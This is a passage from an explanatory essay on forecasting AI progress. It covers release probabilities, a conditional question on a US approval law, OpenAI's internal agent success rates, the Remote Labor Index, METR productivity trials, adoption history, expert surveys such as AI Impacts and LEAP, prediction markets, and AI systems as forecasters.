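chance of public availability = chance the capability exists × chance of release, given that it exists

Both must refer to the same deadline, and the chance of release depends on how much time is left. Suppose the question is whether the public will have access by the end of 2027 to a model with a 50% time horizon of a month of work. The forecaster might estimate:

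| When a developer first has such a model | Chance | Chance of release by the end of 2027 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | 40% | 85% | 34% |
| July to October 2027 | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| November or December 2027 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Total | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The 69% is 48% divided by 70%. In this invented example, a capability is likely to exist but has only about an even chance of reaching the public by the deadline.

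The 70% must refer to the actual frontier. If the forecaster gets the 70% by extending a trend in released models, it already includes the usual delay before release, so multiplying by 69% would count that delay twice. The forecaster should then adjust only for a change in how companies behave.

The question also has to define what counts as a release. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro with part of its hacking ability removed, so a question about a dangerous ability should count a release only if the public version still has that ability. The chance of such a release could be far below 69%, even when the model itself goes on sale on schedule.

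### A conditional forecast on a law

Law already affects how companies prepare their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds that the company's older safety framework doesn't use. In August 2026, American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. By early December, Congress had three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but none of the three had become law.

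A legislator who is deciding how to vote needs conditional questions because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a 20% chance of some event reveals little about whether a given action would change it. Here is a pair:

> (A) If a US federal law that requires a government agency's approval before the release of a frontier AI model is in force on January 1, 2028, will the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by at least 10 points during 2028? (B) If no such law is in force on that date, will the highest score rise by at least 10 points during 2028? Both questions count only models that the American public can download or buy access to. A law is in force once developers must obtain approval, regardless of when it was signed. A law that requires only testing or reporting does not count. Both questions use Epoch AI's public table as it stands on January 31, 2029. The question whose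 condition is not met is void.

Suppose a forecaster answers 45% to A and 80% to B, and gives a 10% chance that the law will be in force. The overall probability of a 10-point rise is then:

0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 80% = 76.5%

The 76.5% alone does not show that the forecaster expects the law to make a large difference. The chance of the law is low because of the timetable as well as the politics. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, another of the three proposals, would start 18 months after passage. Even if the new Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not take effect until the middle of 2028.

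The gap between 45% and 80% may overstate or understate the law's effect, because Congress is more likely to pass such a law in some circumstances than in others. If a disaster prompted the law, companies might have released fewer models in 2028 anyway, and the gap would overstate the effect. If unusually fast progress prompted it, the gap would understate the effect. A forecaster advising on the vote should therefore also estimate both probabilities assuming the bill passes or fails by only one or two votes, since the events leading to either outcome would then be nearly the same.

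### Does competition swamp these choices?

Dafoe makes the best-known objection to all of this. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door, and he replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". On this view, if one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals have to adopt it or lose out. Moonshot's restraint would then leave a gap for another developer to fill, and a company that paused for long enough would become irrelevant.

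When companies decide separately whether to release a capability, one company's restraint may not keep it off the market. If three developers have the capability and each has an independent 50% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the leaders by four to seven months. If a leading American company withheld an ability that others were free to copy, a downloadable model might offer it within about that time.

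If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the four-to-seven-month gap between leaders and followers is one to two doublings, which can determine whether a follower reaches a given capability by December. Followers may also depend on the leaders' releases. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If developers do learn from one another in this way, a leader that keeps its model private also slows its followers, and the gap would grow.

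Competition also has less effect when a company loses little by holding back. Moonshot kept the coding skills that its customers pay for and gave up some hacking ability that most of them do not need. OpenAI's eleven-day pause after a serious incident shows that a company can stop even in a close race, but it is not evidence that one would stop for a year. A law applies to all the companies in a country at once. If the three developers' decisions all depend on the same approval rule, the chance that at least one of them releases a model could fall from 87.5% to about 50%. However, an American law would not prevent a Chinese developer from publishing a model, so its effect on what people can download would depend partly on what China does with its own draft rules.

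A forecaster predicting broad measures over several years should side mostly with Dafoe and give little weight to any one company's restraint. When the forecast is about a specific capability with a deadline less than a year away, the forecaster should work as hard on estimating the chance that it will be released as the chance that it will exist, especially if it is dangerous and earns its developer little money.

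## From test scores to real work and economic effect

A model can be on sale to the public and still do very little of the world's work. Real tasks differ from test tasks in ways that make AI fail, and people may not use AI even for tasks it does well. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what share of a design studio's projects AI will complete in 2028. If AI can complete 40% of them to the clients' standard and the studio gives it a quarter of those, it will complete 10%. A benchmark score is indirect evidence of how many projects AI can complete, but hardly any evidence of how many the studio will give it.

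### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete the work that its own researchers give them. OpenAI explained in September 2026 that it uses an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded. It groups the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. In November OpenAI published these success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

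| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The condition "on their own" makes a large difference. OpenAI's September report also counted successes with human help, and a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of assignments to launch one. They succeeded on 72% of technical questions but only 29% of assignments to build environments for training and testing models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

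Such a change could produce a large rise by itself. Suppose agents succeed all year on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run models for users. If monitoring grows from 10% of assignments to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved. Harder assignments could also hide some of the agents' improvement, and OpenAI found in September that researchers were handing over more long and high-level tasks. If OpenAI published each type's success rate for both months, readers could compare the months with the mix held constant.

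### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to test AI on paid work from many fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

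The best rate rose from 2.5% (six projects) in October 2025 to 15.8% (38 projects) by July 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a rate of 41.3% for that model, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of this rise, because the test setup improved too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July tests, in which each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize its work until that agent accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which is only a quarter of the average fee. Forecasts of what businesses could automate should count the improved setup, since businesses can build similar ones, but anyone extending a trend in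 model performance should not attribute the whole rise to better models.

The July tests also show that results can depend on who does the judging. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models until it agreed with the human evaluators overall, but it passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. To catch a fault, a judge often has to open the files in design software, which AI does badly. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

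The automated judge still ranked the models correctly, so it could help track relative progress. But a forecaster who combined old scores from human judges with new automated ones would see a false jump in performance. OpenAI's classifier may have an easier task, because a training run or a piece of code often leaves a clear record of whether it succeeded. Comparing its verdicts with people's on the newest models would still be worthwhile.

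On these freelance projects, unlike in METR's tests, AI agents did not do worse when the work took people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A time horizon is therefore a poor summary of what AI can do across freelance work, and readers cannot tell from a forecast of an eight-hour horizon which one-day commissions AI could take over.

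### Naam's minutes and METR's hours

The writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that popular time-horizon charts badly mislead people about AI research. He found that agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate. Benchmark-based estimates were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

Naam derived those longer figures from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, using the rule of thumb of five points per doubling; METR did not measure them. METR's 80% figure for the Mythos preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models are probably better than Mythos, so the true gap is probably wider than 12-fold, but part of the 33-fold difference may come from the conversion.

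Familiarity with the project could explain much of the remaining gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own engineers and the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. If they are for a typical programmer, the gap stays at 33-fold. OpenAI's September report describes the estimates only as the time "a human" would take, so the size of the correction is unknown.

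Vague requests also have a large effect at the 80% success level. Suppose one assignment in ten is impossible as worded. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, an agent then has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones. In OpenAI's October data, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent reaches 89% only on tasks about a third as long as those where it reaches 80%. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and says that other reasonable adjustments would not change his conclusions much.

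The choice of tasks also matters. METR picks tasks that a computer can score, which favors well-defined problems. OpenAI's researchers can give an agent tasks it will probably fail, because a failed attempt takes little of their own time. Such attempts lower the success rate, but researchers probably also avoid delegating work they expect to go badly, which would raise it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

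If the gap between benchmark results and real work stayed constant, real-world capability would arrive later but grow just as fast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months if time horizons doubled every four months. Naam goes further and claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

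OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check. If each group of tasks is treated as having a single length, about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer, METR's kind of curve through the two points gives:

| Time horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

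Measured at a 50% success rate, agents on real assignments improved faster than METR's seven-month doubling trend and a little slower than its four-month one, but at 80% they hardly improved. Both results come from the same four numbers, so whether progress on real work is slower than progress on benchmarks depends on how reliable the work has to be.

The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because agents succeeded on far fewer than 80% of the tasks in either group. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% time horizon would rise by only five minutes. A fit that includes OpenAI's shorter tasks would be more reliable. Naam also had more of OpenAI's data, so it is partly a coincidence that he got the same 16 minutes.

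Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark time horizon as the length of job an AI company can safely hand over. The evidence for slower growth is weaker, but slower growth could change a forecast substantially. The time horizon at 80% success would take 20 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours if it doubled every four months, and nearly eight years if it doubled every 19 months. A forecaster interested in reliable work should give the slow case substantial weight until OpenAI has published another year of data.

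### When AI made developers slower

An agent that completes a task may not save time, because a person still has to write the instructions and check the result. In early 2025 METR tested whether AI saves developers time in a trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

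The result is dated because the trial used tools from early 2025, and the developers knew their code so well that they needed little help. In newer data that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thought the follow-up probably understated the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If people withhold the tasks on which AI would help most, the trial measures AI's effect only on the remaining tasks. METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment.

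In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep their agents, iXBT reports. The answers show that the researchers value the agents, but the first METR trial is a reason not to convert such answers into a productivity gain, because developers in that trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

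Heavy use of AI agents does not translate directly into faster AI progress. Agent use at OpenAI rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two rates cover different periods and models, but the 17% difference between them is much smaller than the elevenfold increase in agent use. Much of the extra agent work may have been of low value, or the researchers may have been waiting for compute or for one another.

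### Why adoption takes so long

The standard historical comparison is with electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share did not reach half until about 1920.

Early adopters of electric power often replaced a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when factories put a separate motor on each machine. Owners could then build on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But these changes required new buildings and engineers who knew how to design them, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. Manufacturing productivity surged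 only in the 1920s.

Reorganization can also make productivity look worse before it looks better, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year, and their company assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million, so productivity appears to drop by 10%, although the ten are building something of lasting value that the statistics mostly miss. If the new procedures later allow all 100 to produce $12 million, productivity appears to jump by a third, but part of that jump is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

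Weak productivity figures are therefore just as compatible with a useless technology as with a very useful one, so a forecaster who appeals to the J-curve should name a date by which they expect productivity to start rising.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people and institutions change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They add that caution is often justified in high-stakes work. For example, one company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

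### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI agents might be able to reorganize a workplace around themselves, which electric motors could not do in factories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new employee. Companies might then adopt these stronger systems quickly, without the slow reorganization that weaker ones require.

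There is some evidence for this. The agents tested on the Remote Labor Index operate ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so nobody has to rebuild the software for them. At OpenAI, agents help researchers with the company's own complicated systems. OpenAI reports that several teams that held office hours for technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and that one stopped holding them.

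However, OpenAI's staff are unusually willing and well-informed users with cheap access to the best models. In other companies, the delay may have little to do with technical difficulty. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for autonomy will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. An agent that can write the software connecting it to a hospital's records still cannot accept legal liability for a wrong dose.

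A forecaster should expect fast adoption where one worker can choose the tool and check the output, as in programming. Adoption is likely to be slower, as it was with electrification, where a manager, an insurer and a regulator all have to agree. Better models shorten these delays mainly by building a record of safe use, which takes time however capable the model is.

### Users, working hours and GDP

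AI use has spread far faster than electrification did. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Tech.eu reported 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Many people use both, so the figures cannot be added.

The share of working time spent using AI is a better guide to economic effect than the number of users, which includes people who ask one question a week. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that Americans used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by less than 6%. The share is probably much higher now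 that agents can work unattended for hours, but agents also make an hour of use harder to define.

So far, AI has affected the American economy mostly through construction. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small relative to the investment because GDP counts only domestic production, and most of the money is spent on imports. If a data center costs $1 billion, including $700 million for imported equipment, building it adds only $300 million to GDP.

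A data center adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody ever uses it, so this 0.3% is not evidence that AI makes workers more productive. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Output per hour in the industries that use AI most is better evidence of whether it is useful.

Effects on jobs are just as hard to isolate. At the top 15 technology companies, people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in 2023 and about 7% by late 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Some of the report's panelists blamed AI for the drop, and others blamed the wider economy. Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that many economists attribute rising unemployment among graduates to high interest rates, and suspect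 that some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management.

Chivers was summarizing the survey by Karger and colleagues, which asked economists, technology workers and professional forecasters about the economy under different scenarios for AI progress. Most respondents expected significant advances by 2030. They thought that in the fastest scenarios, economic growth could reach levels not seen since World War II, while a smaller share of people would have or seek a job.

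Asking forecasters about each scenario separately reveals disagreements that a single forecast would hide. Suppose two economists both see a 20% chance of very fast AI progress, and both expect 2% annual growth without it. With fast progress, one expects 3% growth and the other 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%, one percentage point apart. If both knew for certain that fast progress was coming, their forecasts would be five points apart.

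### From adoption back to capability

Adoption also affects later capability, because customer revenue helps pay for the compute for new models. Depth of use matters more to revenue than the number of users. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A million workers who used and paid for that much 250 days a year would bring in $600 billion, not far below the $700 billion or more that the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. A billion users of a free chatbot bring in little beyond advertising revenue. But OpenAI's researchers do not pay list prices from their own budgets, and few employers would spend $600,000 a year on AI for one worker unless it did the work of several people.

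AI developers order data centers one to two years ahead, so disappointing adoption in 2027 would hold back models mainly in 2028 and 2029. A five-year forecast has to allow for this delayed effect.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the capacity of the world's very large data centers to grow about 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. If the energy efficiency of chips also improved 1.4-fold a year, total compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year, and training compute could not keep growing 3.6-fold a year for long.

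The experts made that forecast before technology companies announced their spending plans for 2026, so it may be too low. It also covers data centers that do no AI work. Someone forecasting capabilities for 2030 could publish one estimate that assumes AI companies' combined revenue at least doubles in 2027, and a lower one that assumes it does not.

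## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

A forecast built from trends and inputs leaves out whatever its author did not think of. Other people may have thought of it, so most forecasters also consult experts, forecasting platforms and markets. The estimates they get from these sources depend heavily on who replied, how the question was worded and how the replies were combined.

### The AI Impacts surveys

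AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. In its best-known question, it asks when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks the same question about every occupation instead of every task. The respondent numbers below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026).

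| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 12 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The latest date, 2042, reflects what researchers thought in late 2024, because AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, 21 months after they answered. If time horizons double every four to seven months, they doubled three to five times in between.

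AI Impacts invites to its survey everyone it can reach who published at any of six leading AI venues in a given year. This rule lets outsiders check who counted as an expert, but it misses people who do not publish. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, or 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

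Those researchers have seen unreleased models, so their absence matters, but it probably changes the headline date only a little. Suppose they should have made up a tenth of the sample, none replied, and all would have given a 90% chance by 2042. The average for that year would then have been 54% instead of 50%, bringing the date forward by a few years.

A low response rate distorts a survey only if the people who don't respond would have answered differently. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague to avoid especially attracting people with strong views about AI risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Invitees who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and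 those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other respondents. A more complete response would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

### Why occupations came out at 2098

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it was 56 years later.

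Nobody knows exactly why researchers gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Grace and colleagues point to differences in how the survey asked the two questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have pushed their answers later. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may have dated the actual replacement of workers, although they were instructed to consider only whether it would be feasible.

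AI Impacts could test the first explanation by giving a random half of respondents the occupation question without the list of jobs. Until someone does, a reader who sees only 2042 or only 2098 is missing half the result. The analyst Tom Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks.

A smaller change in wording also shifts the answer by 20 years. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, while the other half estimated probabilities for fixed dates. In the first group, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years. In the second, the median researcher gave a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they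 weight both equally.

This 20-year gap is larger than the 12-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop is still informative because AI Impacts used almost identical wording in both years, so any bias from the wording probably affected both about equally. Changes between surveys are therefore better evidence than the dates themselves. Anyone running a new survey can copy the practice of randomly splitting the sample between two wordings, and should publish both results.

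### From individual answers to one curve

Each researcher supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves' probabilities for each future year, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much each step affects the 2023 result.

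The method of fitting curves to individual answers hardly affects the combined forecast. AI Impacts uses gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually cannot match all three points a respondent gives. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every point exactly, the combined curve barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

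The choice of average matters a great deal. Averaging the years themselves gives nonsense. Asked for the year with a 50% chance for every task, the median researcher said 20 years from then, but the mean was 1,310 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Averaging the probabilities avoids this, but it lets a confident minority pull the result up. These are the answers from researchers who got fixed dates, before any curve fitting:

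| Milestone | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| Every task within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| Every task within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| Every occupation within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| Every occupation within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

The first row matters most for near-term forecasting, and its mean is nearly twice its median. If the minority who gave high numbers know something the rest don't, the median discards information that the mean would keep, but the median is safer if they were careless. Adamczewski used the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

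Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, on the view that they are two wordings of one question:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation gives a median of 2110 for occupations, compared with the published 2116. The move from 2047 to 2073 comes partly from pooling and partly from using the median, so it does not measure the effect of averaging alone. Even so, reanalyzing the same answers moved the headline date by 26 years. Adamczewski recommends publishing the 20% and 80% dates along with the spread of opinion. A single median year cannot show that the middle half of researchers gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048.

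### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions every month to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping what these groups believe and why, so the institute analyses panelists' written reasons as well as their numerical forecasts. Choosing panelists by profession brings in people who never publish at AI conferences, but it also makes the results depend on the institute's judgment of who is an expert.

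The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people replied. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts moved further, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a full level and 11% lowering theirs by more than a full level.

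The panel's 2026 median forecast of 2050 for general human-level AI assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, and interpolating between the two dates puts an even chance without the condition at about 2057. To meet the forecast's demanding definition, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

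The shorter-term forecasts are more useful for the next five years. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037.

A median can also hide a split. Sarma and colleagues note that when the panel was asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower. (A mathematician working with Claude solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.)

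### What the panel's 23% meant

The institute asked its expert panelists what share of them would say, in 2030, that a scenario of rapid AI progress had best matched events. It first reported the result, 23%, as if it were the chance the experts gave to that scenario happening by 2030.

The average predicted share can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose every panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The average predicted share is 23%, and so is the probability of rapid progress. But suppose instead that every panelist is certain the evidence will be mixed, with 23% of the panel choosing "rapid" and the rest choosing something slower. The average predicted share is still 23%, but nobody expects the rapid scenario to be the panel's top choice.

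A reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, says the blogger titotal played an important part in getting the error fixed. The corrected report says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say events most closely match the rapid scenario. In the 2026 question about general AI, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that general AI existed. That answer is a probability, but it is still a forecast of the panel's opinion.

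### Superforecasters, Metaculus and prediction markets

AI researchers who answer a survey are paid the same whether they turn out to be right or wrong. Superforecasters have a reputation to protect, which they earned on questions outside their own professions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But they know less than researchers about how models work, and hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten.

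On Metaculus, volunteers choose their own questions and compete mostly for points. Participants in its summer 2026 cup shared $5,000. Traders can earn far more on prediction markets such as Kalshi. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had gained about $6,000 (6%) since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its system's forecasts differed from the market price. Markets also give people with inside knowledge of an AI company a reason to bet on what they know, so the price can reflect more information than any survey.

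That incentive works only if enough people trade. In a thinly traded market, one person's bet can move the price a long way, and the price stays there until someone bets against it. Distant deadlines make this worse. Suppose a contract costs 55 cents and pays $1 if some AI milestone happens within four years, and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. The expected gain is 9%. Lending the money at 4% a year would earn 17% over the four years without the risk, so the trader has no financial reason to correct the price. Play-money markets avoid the lost interest, but they also remove most of the reward for doing research.

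Market prices can also become outdated. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 3,175 settled market questions and found that the market's price had a Brier score of 0.0843 on one date and 0.0767 ten days later, so ten days of news removed about 9% of the error. Before relying on a price, a forecaster should check how much money is behind it and when someone last traded.

### AI systems as forecasters

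AI systems can now make forecasts at low cost on any question. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people on ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked above their median forecast on the platform questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached statistical parity.

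The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The institute last collected forecasts from its superforecasters in July 2024, and has since used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering other questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, while Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

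The entrants also saw a market price for each platform question, and most entries would have done better to copy it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. On the benchmark's index, repeating the price would earn about 71 points, and answering 50% every time earns 50. The institute's baseline models scored about 68 when given the price and 51.5 without it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored higher than repeating the price would, so they may have added information beyond it.

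Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions don't rely on the old human baseline. They also avoid the risk, present when AI is tested on past events, that information about the outcome leaks in. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of superforecaster parity that rest on such tests. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete.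 He works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasting systems.

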